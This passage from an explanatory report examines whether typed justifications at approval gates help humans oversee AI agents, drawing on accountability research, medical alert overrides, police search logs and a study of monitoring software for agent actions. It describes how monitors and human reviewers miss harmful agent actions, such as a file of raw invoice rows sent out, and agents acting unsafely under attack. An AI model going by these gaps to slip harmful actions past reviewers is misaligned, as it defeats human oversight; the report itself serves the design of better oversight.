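The wait would have to last as long as writing a reason takes, so that extra time could not explain any difference between the two. The researchers would also need to count how often people refused harmless commands, and to show the dangerous command at a random point in the session. If writing reasons helped at the fifth prompt but people were typing only "ok" by the hundredth, an average over the whole session would hide the change.

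## Reasons that someone else will check

A colleague, a supervisor or an auditor may also read a written reason. A reviewer who expects a security engineer to read it next week has an extra motive to open `report.csv` before writing that it holds only summary totals. Psychologists call the expectation of having to explain oneself "accountability". Their experiments suggest that it can make people think harder, but can also make them cautious or conformist without improving their judgement.

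### When being answerable improves thinking

Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, define accountability by who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. In some of the experiments they review, accountable people estimated probabilities better and took more notice of evidence against their theories. In others, they stuck with failing projects, gave weight to uninformative clues or avoided risk indiscriminately.

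Lerner and Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), is the best-known attempt to explain the difference. According to the summary in Wilkins's *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (2019), accountability usually helped most when people learned before deciding that they would have to explain themselves, and when they didn't know what their audience thought. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added the conditions that people respect the audience and don't feel pressed to justify what they have already said or done. He said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

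These conditions apply because people have easier ways to satisfy an audience than thinking. In the model that *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) tested, people who know the audience's views shift their own towards them. If they don't know those views, they have to anticipate objections, so they examine the evidence more critically. People who have already committed themselves to a position tend to look for arguments to defend it.

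Approval gates often don't meet these conditions. A developer whose manager cares mainly about speed can guess which reasons the manager will like. If the manager has just blamed a colleague for a deleted database, the safe choice is to refuse, which takes no more thought than approving. It would be harder to guess what a randomly chosen colleague wants to read, though Wilkins points out that people at work usually know their audience. Past decisions are also a problem, because a reviewer who has already approved `python3 setup.py` twenty times has those approvals to defend.

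Tetlock and Mellers use signal detection theory to argue that accountability can only change which errors people make, unless it changes what information they gather or how they process it. Without such a change, accountability at an approval gate would affect how readily people approve actions (c), but not how well they distinguish actions they should approve from those they should reject (d′).

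### Checking the reasoning or the result

Psychologists distinguish process accountability, in which an auditor judges a reviewer's reasoning, from outcome accountability, in which the auditor judges whether the decision turned out well. Outcomes are a poor guide when harm is rare. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who approves all 100 prompts a day has a 61% chance of approving nothing harmful in a five-day week. People can also manipulate outcome measures. Tetlock and Mellers recount how managers at H. J. Heinz, whose bonuses depended on rising earnings, produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and paid for services.

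People whose reasoning will be judged may put their effort into looking rigorous. Judging reasoning also suits some decisions better than others. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability in relatively simple tasks, where each clue counts separately, but not in tasks where the meaning of one clue depends on another. The `report.csv` request is closer to the second kind, because the reviewer can spot the leak only by connecting the file with the source of its data.

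People may do better when they answer for both their reasoning and their results. In a long-running forecasting study, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for their reasoning. But answering for their reasoning did lead people to share knowledge more effectively, which made observers more accurate. A good written reason for an approval could similarly help the next reviewer, even if it didn't help the person who wrote it.

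### Accountability and automated advice

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether accountability makes people check a machine's advice. Participants used an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong directions that other instruments contradicted. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions caught more of the events the aid missed and followed fewer of its wrong directions.

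The result was less clear with professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling them they were accountable had no significant effect on how well they did. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The feeling may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. Either way, telling people that somebody may read the log is not enough to make them feel accountable, and professionals may already feel as accountable as an experimenter can make them.

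Two small experiments give some further support. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid caused extra errors only among students who were not accountable for their decisions. Wilkins tested whether accountability works without an authority figure in the room, as it would have to at an approval gate. He told half of 40 participants that they would be interviewed after a computer game and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed on 3 of 11 measures, all about how they played. They did not differ reliably in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, so it is doubtful that accountability explains the difference in play. Wilkins also notes that nobody knows how long such effects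 last.

### Email dialogs with an auditor behind them

Audited dialogs come closer to an approval gate. They build on the changing Thunderbird dialogs, which people could get past by choosing an untrue answer. To deter this, Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007), in *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs*, added a warning to each dialog that auditors might review the answers. A final screen said that confirming would send the answers, message and attachment to the auditors, and listed the possible penalties.

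In the study described in Villamarín Salomón's dissertation, seven people did the same office task as in the test of the changing dialogs, first with ordinary Thunderbird and then with the audited dialogs. Opening any of the eight attachments they did not need counted as an unjustified risk. The first violation locked the participant out of email for three minutes and the second for six. Each later violation locked them out for another six minutes and took $1 from their pay.

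People opened 66% of the unjustified attachments when using ordinary Thunderbird and 27% when using the audited dialogs. In both rounds, they opened every justified attachment and took about the same time to finish. The dissertation counts accepting a justified risk as a "hit", whereas for approval gates the term usually means refusing an unjustified one. By the usual definition, the hit rate rose from 34% to 73%.

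The false-alarm rate is much less certain because it is based on only 14 decisions, with seven people each judging two justified attachments. Even if the dialogs made people refuse 10% of justified attachments, there would be about a 23% chance of seeing no refusals. Practice may also explain part of the improvement.

Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón found that people accepted significantly fewer unjustified risks with audited dialogs than with the changing dialogs alone. That difference is the best available estimate of auditing's effect, but it also includes the effect of the penalties. Software detected each violation and locked the participant out seven seconds later. A human auditor who reads a log a week afterwards could not respond nearly as fast, and Villamarín-Salomón considers delay one of the main obstacles to punishing insecure behaviour.

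The participants also chose their answers from menus, so they were accountable for the truth of claims that somebody else had worded. The experiment is therefore better evidence for checking people's answers than for asking people to write them in free text.

### Rewards in place of penalties

Participants disliked the audited dialogs, rating their willingness to recommend them to a friend at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some thought the penalties were unfair because they had trusted a message that seemed to come from a coworker and because the auditors' notice did not explain well enough what was wrong with the message.

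Villamarín Salomón tried the opposite approach with 12 other people. The program praised them when they rejected an unjustified attachment or opened a justified one. It also paid them 70 cents for every second good decision, and later for every third.

| | Audited, with penalties | Rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7 | 12 |
| Unjustified risks accepted with ordinary Thunderbird | 66% | 82% |
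| Unjustified risks accepted with the new version | 27% | 20%, then 15% |
| Justified risks accepted with the new version | 100% | 98%, then 100% |
| Willingness to recommend it, out of 5 | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The rewarded group improved significantly more and worked faster. Seven of its members came back after an average of 40 days, and none accepted an unjustified risk. They were still receiving occasional rewards, though, so this does not show that the habit would last without rewards. Only the 11 people who had already learned to tell the risks apart could return, and four of them did not. The experiments ran separately, with different groups and mixes of messages, so the comparison between rewards and penalties is rough.

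Even so, the rewards have an advantage that does not depend on these small numbers, because they gave people no reason to refuse everything. The penalties fell only on people who accepted an unjustified risk, so the safest course was to refuse. The rewarded version also paid people to accept justified risks. An auditor at an approval gate could similarly discourage blanket refusal by counting a reviewer's refusals of harmless actions as mistakes.

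If an organisation uses penalties, explaining them first seems to help. Another group watched a seven-minute film before using a version with penalties. In the film, an office worker accepted one bad attachment and then handled two others correctly. The group learned to avoid unjustified risks faster than people who had not seen the film, and they minded the system less.

### A justification in the patient's record

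The strongest evidence for written reasons that other people can read comes from medicine. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and influenza, although the drugs don't work against these illnesses. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The trial lasted 18 months, far longer than any experiment on retyping or on written reasons for AI advice.

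In one arm, called accountable justification, a clinician who ordered an antibiotic was prompted to type a reason, which appeared in the patient's record as an "antibiotic justification note". If the clinician left the box empty, the record showed that no justification was given. Cancelling the order dismissed the prompt. In another arm, clinicians were shown alternative treatments. In the third, peer comparison, clinicians received emails telling them whether they were among the "top performers" with the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing. Some practices received more than one intervention and some received none.

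Linder and colleagues (2017) then followed the practices for a year after the interventions stopped. The table shows how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics at visits for conditions that did not call for them.

| | Start of trial | Month 18 | When the interventions stopped | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.1% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
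| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The two studies estimated the rates separately, so the second and third columns do not match exactly. Prescribing fell by 11 percentage points even without an intervention, perhaps because all the clinicians had received some education on the guidelines and knew they were in a study. Accountable justification reduced it by about 7 points more, so without a control group, the full 18-point drop would have been attributed to the prompt.

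That is a large effect for one sentence of typing, and it lasted as long as the prompt was in use. These clinicians responded to their prompt differently from Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that they saw it only when they ordered an antibiotic for certain conditions. They had also chosen the action themselves, like people deleting a GitHub repository.

Within a year of the prompt's removal, the gap between this group and the practices with no intervention shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6. If writing reasons had taught the clinicians to judge better, or given them a new habit, more of the gap should have remained. It seems more likely that they behaved differently because they had to explain themselves, or because cancelling the order was easier than typing a reason.

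The trial cannot separate those two explanations because it had no group that typed reasons nobody would read. Peer comparison required no typing and still reduced prescribing by about 5 points more than no intervention, and more of its effect lasted. Evidently, learning how their decisions compare with other people's can change what people do, even when they don't have to write a reason.

It is also unclear whether the clinicians' judgement improved. The main results cover conditions for which an antibiotic is the wrong choice, so they give a hit rate: the share of these cases in which clinicians withheld antibiotics, which rose from about 77% to 95%. Calculating d′ would also require knowing how often clinicians withheld antibiotics from patients who needed them. Clinicians could also have avoided the prompt by recording a different diagnosis.

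### New York's rule for police stops

The New York Police Department tested written reasons on a much larger scale from March 2013. Officers who stopped and questioned someone on the street had long filled in a form with boxes to tick, such as "furtive movements". A new order required them to also explain in writing why they had made the stop, for their supervisors to review.

Mummolo (2018), in *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, used the department's records to compare stops before and after the order. The share of stops that turned up evidence of the suspected crime rose immediately. This is fairly good evidence that the order caused the rise, since a gradual shift in crime or policing would not produce a sudden jump. Officers told Mummolo in interviews that they took the order as a sign that managers were watching more closely, and that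 they became more cautious about whom they stopped.

More productive stops do not prove that officers had become better at recognising suspects. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people an officer notices are carrying a weapon, and the officer stops 60% of those and 10% of the others. That makes 110 stops, of which 12, or 11%, find a weapon. If the officer becomes more reluctant to stop people but is no better at telling them apart (d′ is 1.53 in both cases), the officer might stop 30% of those carrying a weapon and 2% of the others. The success rate would double to about 23%, but the officer would find half as many weapons.

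The officers' explanation fits this kind of shift. The shift may still have been a great improvement, because every unproductive stop imposes on an innocent person, and in this example the number of those stops falls from 98 to about 20. At an approval gate, the same shift would hold up harmless work.

Officers also had good reason to believe that someone would read what they wrote. The department was then defending a major lawsuit over its stops, and the order came from senior commanders. A text box that a software team adds to a permission prompt gives people no such reason unless the team's managers back it up.

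### Sampling reasons and planting test prompts

Reading every reason would be impractical for most organisations. If 50 reviewers each answer 100 prompts a day, an auditor who spends 30 seconds on each reason would need almost 42 hours to read one day's reasons. A random 2% sample would take 50 minutes. Reviewers don't know which reasons the auditor will read, so even a small sample can make them write every reason carefully.

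Sampling works well for finding reviewers who have stopped trying. At a 2% sampling rate, the auditor reads about ten reasons from each reviewer in a working week. If half of a reviewer's reasons are worthless, the ten will almost certainly include at least one. If a tenth are worthless, the chance is 65%.

Auditing a sample works badly for finding harmful actions. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, these reviewers would see five harmful actions a day. If they approved four of them each day, the sample would include one about every 12 or 13 working days, and the auditor would still have to recognise it as harmful from the request and the reason.

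Seeded test prompts, which are fake requests with a known right answer, avoid this problem. Villamarín Salomón proposed them for email. Auditors would choose attachments that they had already classified as unjustified risks, and send them to employees in messages marked with a hidden header that the software could recognise. The software could then judge each employee's response and react at once, and the auditors would read less real correspondence. In the rewarded version, the header also carried a digital signature so that employees could not earn money by sending themselves easy tests.

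The software at an approval gate would have to ensure that approving a test had no effect. Anthropic's vendor ensured this when it changed the text of one prompt. Refusing a test should not disrupt the agent either, so the gate could show that the request was a test and then display the real one. The tests also need to resemble the mistakes that agents make. If every test is an obvious attempt to delete the whole disk, reviewers will learn to recognise tests and may still approve sending the raw invoice rows to the auditor.

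If one prompt in every 100 were a test, each reviewer would get about 20 tests a month. A reviewer who refused 12 of the 20 would have a measured hit rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, which is too wide a range for ranking individuals. The whole team would produce 1,000 results a month, enough to measure its average to within about 3 points and to notice a decline. The auditor would also need harmless requests with known answers to measure false alarms.

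Tests could also improve reviewing itself. They would make harmful requests less rare, and frequent targets with feedback were the only remedy that raised detection in Wolfe's search experiments. But tests could also make reviewers refuse too much harmless work. In the earlier example, with one harmful action in 1,000 and a wrong approval 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the best policy refused 23% of harmful actions and 1.2% of harmless ones. Adding ten tests per 1,000 prompts, and punishing a missed test as severely as a real harmful approval, would raise the reviewer's best refusal rates to about 80% and 24%. Reviewers would be holding up harmless work to protect themselves from the auditor. Lighter penalties for missed tests, with some credit for approving harmless requests, would reduce that incentive.

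### What the record is worth under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not require them to write down why they accepted an output. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, it requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

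Whether this applies to an AI agent depends on what the agent is used for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that tidies a company's database would not.

These duties have not started yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

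A log of written reasons would therefore be supporting evidence, not a way to comply. The test under the article is whether people were able to oversee the system effectively, and thousands of two-second approvals would suggest that they were not, whatever reasons were written beside them. Results from seeded test prompts would be more direct evidence, because they show how often reviewers refused what they should have refused.

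## Empty, copied and uninformed reasons

Requiring written reasons will fill a log with text, whether or not anyone reviews the requests. Reviewers can type random letters, make up an explanation for something they approved out of habit, or paste in what the agent wrote. Even an honest and specific reason is no protection if the reviewer couldn't tell from the prompt what the action would do. Hospitals and police forces have collected typed reasons for years, and their logs give some idea of how often the text is worthless.

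### What doctors type to get past a drug alert

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.2 million drug alerts that clinicians at two hospitals in Riyadh overrode between June 2015 and December 2017. To override an alert, the clinician had to pick an entry from a menu and could then type an explanation.

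| Recorded reason | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| "Physician approved override" | 43.4% |
| "No overridden reason selected" | 37.7% |
| "Physician reviewed drug interaction" | 7.8% |
| Other menu entries | 10.9% |
| Typed text | 0.3% |

The most common entry only repeated that a physician had overridden the alert, and the second most common let people complete a compulsory menu without giving a reason. Together, these two entries accounted for 81% of overrides. Of the 13,461 typed entries, 9,158 (68%) were meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Some of the others appealed to authority ("allowed by doctor"). A few explained the decision, including one about a patient who was struggling because their refills were due at different times.

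The overrides were much better than the reasons written for them. Two clinical pharmacists compared 307 of them with the patients' records and judged 79% appropriate. The sample overrepresented rare alerts. Weighting each type by how often it occurred gives about 87%, although that figure depends heavily on 37 alerts about duplicate drugs. For alerts about newly recorded allergies, they judged only 16 of 37 overrides appropriate. A supervisor looking for the other 21 would get little help from the log, because four out of five entries explain nothing.

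Other hospitals have similar records. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care, judged 158 of 496 overrides inappropriate. Clinicians chose "other" as the reason 98 times but typed an explanation only 18 times. At the hospital in Medina that Alanazi and colleagues studied, doctors selected no reason for 13% of overrides and typed one for 0.6%. Even when clinicians give a reason, the pharmacists who review their orders often find it ambiguous, according to *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* (Russ, Chen and colleagues, 2015).

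Part of the fault lies with the alerts, because it is hard for a doctor to give a serious reason for ignoring a pointless warning. *Doctors override automated alerts on potential drug interactions*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, mentions alerts about pairs of drugs that don't interact, such as some combinations of a cream and a tablet. It also mentions that some typed reasons were sarcastic.

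Doctors sometimes write a useful explanation when they have one to give. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The alert appeared 1,243 times and drew 98 typed comments. Many gave usable explanations, such as that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug or that another doctor was responsible for the decision.

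Comments like these can help to fix the alerts. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) cites an alert that recommended insulin for emergency patients. Doctors kept overriding it with comments such as "patient is already on insulin", and investigators found that a logical error made the alert miss some earlier doses. An organisation could likewise use the reasons given at an approval gate to find rules that keep stopping harmless commands.

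### "idk" as a reason to search 82,413 cameras

Flock Safety, a US company, operates cameras that photograph passing vehicles and read their licence plates. Police can search the network to see where a vehicle has been, and until late 2025 the search form asked them to type a reason. Their entries show what people write when they have to fill in a text box before they can get on with their work, although this was not an approval gate, because nobody else had to approve the search.

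In May 2025, an officer in Goshen searched data from 82,413 cameras and gave "idk" ("I don't know") as the reason. Alajaji and Maass (2026) found this entry for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and reported it in *The High Crime of “LMAO”*. According to International Business Times' *Cops Searched Flock's 19,000-Camera Surveillance Network for Reasons Like 'LMAO' and 'IDK'*, the group also found that officers at over 30 agencies had entered "TBD" in more than 6,300 searches, and that one officer had written "robbery I don't remember the case number leave me alone".

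Jokes and gibberish are a small part of the problem. Wisconsin Examiner's *Waukesha Sheriff’s Flock Cameras Raise Questions* (2025) cites an audit of 11.4 million searches over six months. Only 22,743 searches (0.2%) gave just dots as the reason, while roughly 1.65 million (about 14.5%) gave only the word "investigation". Software can easily reject dots, but rejecting "investigation" is much harder. The word is probably true most of the time, but an officer tracking a former partner could type it just as easily.

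Vague entries turn up in many places. WHRO (2026) describes searches in Virginia with reasons such as "CJ", "inv" and "T". In Austin, more than 20% of searches in two separate quarters had neither a case number nor a clear reason, according to Austin Chronicle's *Emails Reveal Improper Use by APD of License Plate Reader Program*. These searches may well have been legitimate. The sheriff's department in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, told Wisconsin Examiner that entries such as "f" and "hunt" referred to investigations, but no outsider could confirm that from the log, and the department refused to explain the entries because some investigations were still active.

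Supervisors could have asked officers about such reasons, but often didn't. A Waukesha officer entered a single dot as the reason for nearly 400 searches, and the police department corrected this only after a journalist contacted it. In Fall River, where officers made more than 15,000 searches in 2025, the acting police chief said it would be "unreasonable" to go through old entries line by line. La Nación's *Fall River police entered vague, nonsensical reasons for Flock searches* reports that his supervisors look for trends and investigate further only after something like a complaint.

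People may also write vaguer reasons when readers outside the organisation could see them. Some police departments released search logs without properly removing sensitive details, and a public website made the logs searchable. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be As Vague As Permissible* reports that police were then advised to keep their reasons vague. Their concern was legitimate, since a detailed reason can expose an investigation or the person under suspicion. People who review an agent's actions may have similar concerns if their reasons would reveal customer data or a security weakness. These reviewers need to know who will read the log, and the organisation may have to keep sensitive details in a separate record that fewer people can read.

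### Flock's attempts to get better reasons

Flock's first fix, introduced in June 2025, was a filter on the words officers typed. It was supposed to block searches that a state prohibited, such as abortion-related searches in Illinois. Officers soon found that the filter accepted "investigation" and even "hehehe", according to the ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026).

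In December 2025, Flock added a compulsory menu of offence types. *Offense Type Dropdown* (Thomas, 2025) presents the menu as a way to get clearer records without slowing officers down. The typed reason became optional unless the officer chose "Other" or the police agency required it. The menu got rid of gibberish and made searches easier to count, but it didn't check whether the chosen offence was the real purpose. EFF objected that it would make improper searches look more respectable. Some options are also hard to interpret, and van Pelt, in *Disproportionate by Default*, points to "Traffic Infraction - Criminal Justice Purpose", which Texas state police use often.

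At the same time, Flock reduced what agencies could see about other agencies' searches of their cameras. Flock Safety (2025) told customers by email that the logs they receive of these searches would no longer include the typed reason, the officer's name or the plate searched. Flock said this would protect investigations and officers. It also meant that the agency that owned the cameras could no longer question the reason given for a search.

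The changes Flock announced in August 2026 are more promising because they connect the reason to other records. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, says that by the end of the year every police search will need a case code. Officers can skip the code in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for an administrator. The code must come from the department's own records system, according to Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026). Officers in Fall River were already entering case numbers for more than half their searches that August.

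A case code is easier to check than "investigation", but an officer can still enter a genuine code for an improper search. The ACLU of Oregon adds that members of the public can't realistically request the file for every case in a log. Flock has a second tool, Audit Assistance, which looks for suspicious patterns such as one officer searching for the same plate under several case numbers. Techlicious reports that a sheriff in Georgia credited it with exposing three former deputies accused of tracking people they knew. The ACLU replies that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the arrests can't show whether the tool catches 95% of them or 5%.

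An approval gate can copy the better part of this design. When the agent wants to drop `orders_2023`, the form could ask for a backup's identifier as well as a reason. Software could check that the backup exists and contains the orders table, and that someone has tested restoring it. This would expose an invented backup immediately, but somebody would still have to judge whether the reason is good enough, because the check wouldn't show whether the finance team still needs the table every day.

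### Sincere explanations of choices people did not make

People can also write a detailed and sincere reason that had nothing to do with their decision. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

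People detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps, even counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. In the other cases, they explained a choice they had not made. Some praised features, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had been handed. The researchers called this choice blindness. They found no clear difference in specificity or certainty between the explanations for swapped photographs and those for real choices.

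That last result is a problem for approval gates because it suggests that an auditor can't identify made-up reasons by looking for vague ones. Someone who clicks "Approve" before being asked for a reason can look back at `DROP TABLE orders_2023`, think of a plausible justification and believe it was their reason all along.

The comparison has limits. Most people can't say exactly why they prefer a face, so they may have to make up a reason even when nobody swaps the photographs. A reviewer who has just tested a backup can report that test, and reviewers also know which button they pressed. The experiment shows that a convincing explanation is weak evidence of how someone decided, but it doesn't show that reasons for approvals are usually invented.

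One fix is to ask for the reason before the "Approve" button becomes active, as Liu did in experiments with Chinese judges. The software can also record what the reviewer opened. If a reviewer writes that `report.csv` contains only summary totals, but the log shows they never opened it, an auditor has good grounds to ask how they knew.

### Why a minimum length does not help

Requiring at least 50 characters would stop people typing "ok", but an experiment at a photocopier suggests why it might only make empty reasons look better. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), someone approached people who were about to use a copier and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason, that the person was in a rush, and some heard an empty one, "because I have to make copies". Everyone at a copier has to make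 copies, so this added nothing.

| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| To copy 5 pages | 60% agreed | 93% agreed | 94% agreed |
| To copy 20 pages | 24% agreed | 24% agreed | 42% agreed |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for the small request but did not help with the large one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a familiar request when little is at stake and pay attention to its content when agreeing would be a real inconvenience.

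The famous result for small requests is uncertain, because each group had only about 15 people and the gap between 60% and 93% could be chance. In a partial replication, *Mindlessness or Mindfulness?* (1985), Folkes found that people were less willing to agree when the asker's reason was that they didn't want to wait, so people must have taken in the reason even though the favour was small.

Langer and colleagues studied people who heard reasons, so their experiment applies more to an auditor skimming a log than to the reviewer who writes it. To that auditor, "I approve this command because the agent needs to run this command" looks like a justification. A 50-character minimum would accept that sentence, which is 66 characters long, as well as the Flock entry that ended "leave me alone". It would reject "Backup restores; no reads since March", which is far more useful, and "patient declined",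 a perfectly good explanation that one doctor gave for not ordering a flu vaccine.

A length rule slows approval, but a forced wait would do the same without filling the log with padding. To get better information, it makes more sense to ask a question with a short factual answer, such as who last used the table or where the file's contents came from.

### Reasons that a model wrote

The agent has usually explained its request, so the easiest way to fill the box is to copy that explanation. The record for the orders table included the agent's statement "Table appears unused; dropping it frees 40 GB." A reviewer who pastes this into the reason field creates two matching entries from one source, and an auditor may mistake them for two independent opinions. Some of Tao's students similarly justified flawed suggestions by repeating the benefits GPT-4.1 had described.

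Software can catch plain copying by comparing the reviewer's reason with the agent's explanation, or prevent it by blocking paste and hiding the explanation until the reviewer has written something. Timing can also help detect copying, since nobody can type the 13-word reason about the backup within two seconds of the prompt appearing.

A reviewer can still ask another model to write a fresh reason. There seem to be no published figures on how often people do this at approval gates or how it affects their decisions. The closest evidence is Liu's finding that judges became more biased when they delegated the writing, though they delegated it to people rather than models.

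Rather than only writing the reason, a model with access to the database could look up who last read the table and test the backup, and its report might be better than anything a busy developer would produce. The results from Anthropic's testers suggest that such automated review may be well worth having, but the organisation should record in the log that the model did the check. Otherwise it will count one model's opinion as human oversight of another.

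Organisations could also have a language model grade reasons as reviewers write them and ask for more detail when a reason is vague. No published study seems to have tested this at approval gates either. Liu and colleagues tested a related task at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where clinicians typed 85,886 comments about alerts in one year. Two physicians and GPT-4 each summarised 3,919 comments about eight of the alerts, and five experts rated the summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4's summaries scored 3.4 for completeness on a five-point scale, and the physicians' scored 2.7. Scores for clarity and accuracy were about the same, and the experts found no invented content in GPT-4's summaries.

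So a language model can probably summarise what an organisation's reviewers tend to write, at least if someone first removes the empty comments. The researchers had already deleted blank comments, single characters and entries such as "ok" and "n/a". But finding common themes in hundreds of comments is a different task from judging one of them. Liu and colleagues also cite an older, much simpler statistical model for identifying important comments, which would rank an important comment above an unimportant one about 74% of the time (a d′ of about 0.9). Current language models should do considerably better.

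Even a good grader would annoy reviewers. Suppose a reviewer writes 100 reasons a day, 10 of them vague, and the grader flags 90% of the vague ones and 10% of the rest. It would send back 18 reasons a day, half of them fine. Reviewers would soon learn which phrases the grader accepts, or have a model find them. A more basic problem is that a specific reason can be false. The grader would give full marks to "Last night's backup restores cleanly on staging" even if there was no backup. A proper test would therefore have to include specific but false reasons, and give the grader access to the records that contradict them.

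### Honest reasons from people who could not see the harm

In the `report.csv` case, an attentive reviewer could write "The recipient is the approved auditor, and this is the report the user asked for." Both statements are true and specific. The reviewer has read the request, used their own words and given the reason before deciding. The raw invoice rows still go to the auditor, because nothing in the prompt shows that the file contains them.

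Hossain and colleagues designed their most helpful prompt to prevent this failure. It shows the combined effect of the new action and the earlier steps without labeling it a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare that effect with the user's original instruction, which appears on the same screen. Each statement about the effect links to the logged events behind it. The statements come from software that records the agent's actions and don't rely on the agent's own account.

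The table compares this prompt with the one that listed the same facts in time order. The 20 volunteers in each group judged 120 unsafe requests in total.

| Unsafe requests approved | Log in time order | Combined effect stated |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39 of 120 | 29 of 120 |
| Harm visible in the request itself | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Harm visible only from earlier steps | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Workflows with 12 steps | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
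| Harm that depends on a chain of several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that stating the combined effect cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. Under their statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies between a fall of 19.7 points and a rise of 3.8 (the 95% credible interval). A useful improvement is more likely than not, but a small increase in unsafe approvals is also possible. They did not preregister the analysis and describe it as exploratory.

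The volunteers also answered more questions about the requests correctly when the prompt stated the combined effect (82% versus 77%), although this difference could be due to chance too. They decided about five seconds faster, so the clearer prompt at least seems to have saved them some work.

The last row of the table shows no benefit for harm that depended on a chain of several steps. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to convey such a chain and propose a diagram or a step-by-step explanation. With only 30 requests per group, the result is tentative. Across the whole study, people who were shown the combined effect still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Some probably didn't read it, or didn't compare it with the user's instruction.

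A written reason might help these people. If reviewers had to explain how the action fitted the user's instruction, they would have to write "summary totals only" beside "raw invoice rows". The study did not include written reasons, so nobody knows whether this would lower the figure further. But it does suggest showing the consequence on the screen first, and asking for a reason only once the screen contains what the reviewer needs to write one.

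The prompt then depends on the software behind it. In a separate test without human reviewers, Hossain and colleagues gave the monitoring software 120 harmful actions. It flagged 107, missed 7 and marked the other 6 as lacking enough evidence to judge. It also raised 5 false alarms on 120 harmless actions. When its log of the agent's steps was incomplete, it detected 51 of 80 cases of harm that depended on earlier steps, down from 69.

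A connection the software misses is worse than a blank space, because the reviewer sees a tidy statement with nothing alarming in it and has good reason to trust it. The reviewer's written reason will then repeat the software's mistake. Hossain and colleagues recognise this danger and call for a study that shows people deliberately wrong statements to see whether they notice.

The software can also block actions without asking anyone. When it blocked every action it had flagged or couldn't judge, one of the two agents tested carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 runs under attack, down from 52, and finished 100 of 120 harmless tasks (83%), down from 104. With the incomplete log, that agent finished only 77% of harmless tasks because the software could no longer judge many ordinary actions.

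Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the cases the software can't judge to a person, with a note of what is missing. The note would give the reviewer something definite to find out. For example, if the note identified a gap in the log just before the agent created `report.csv`, the reviewer could open the file and write down what was in it. The reviewer couldn't reliably get that answer from the agent's explanation, and an auditor could check the reviewer's answer by opening the same file.

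## Which actions should need a reason, and which answer should carry it

A team that wants written reasons must decide which actions need them, and whether people have to explain approvals, refusals or both. Current agent tools that let people add text mostly do so for refusals, so approving is quicker. Requiring text only for approvals would make refusing quicker.

### How typing tips the decision

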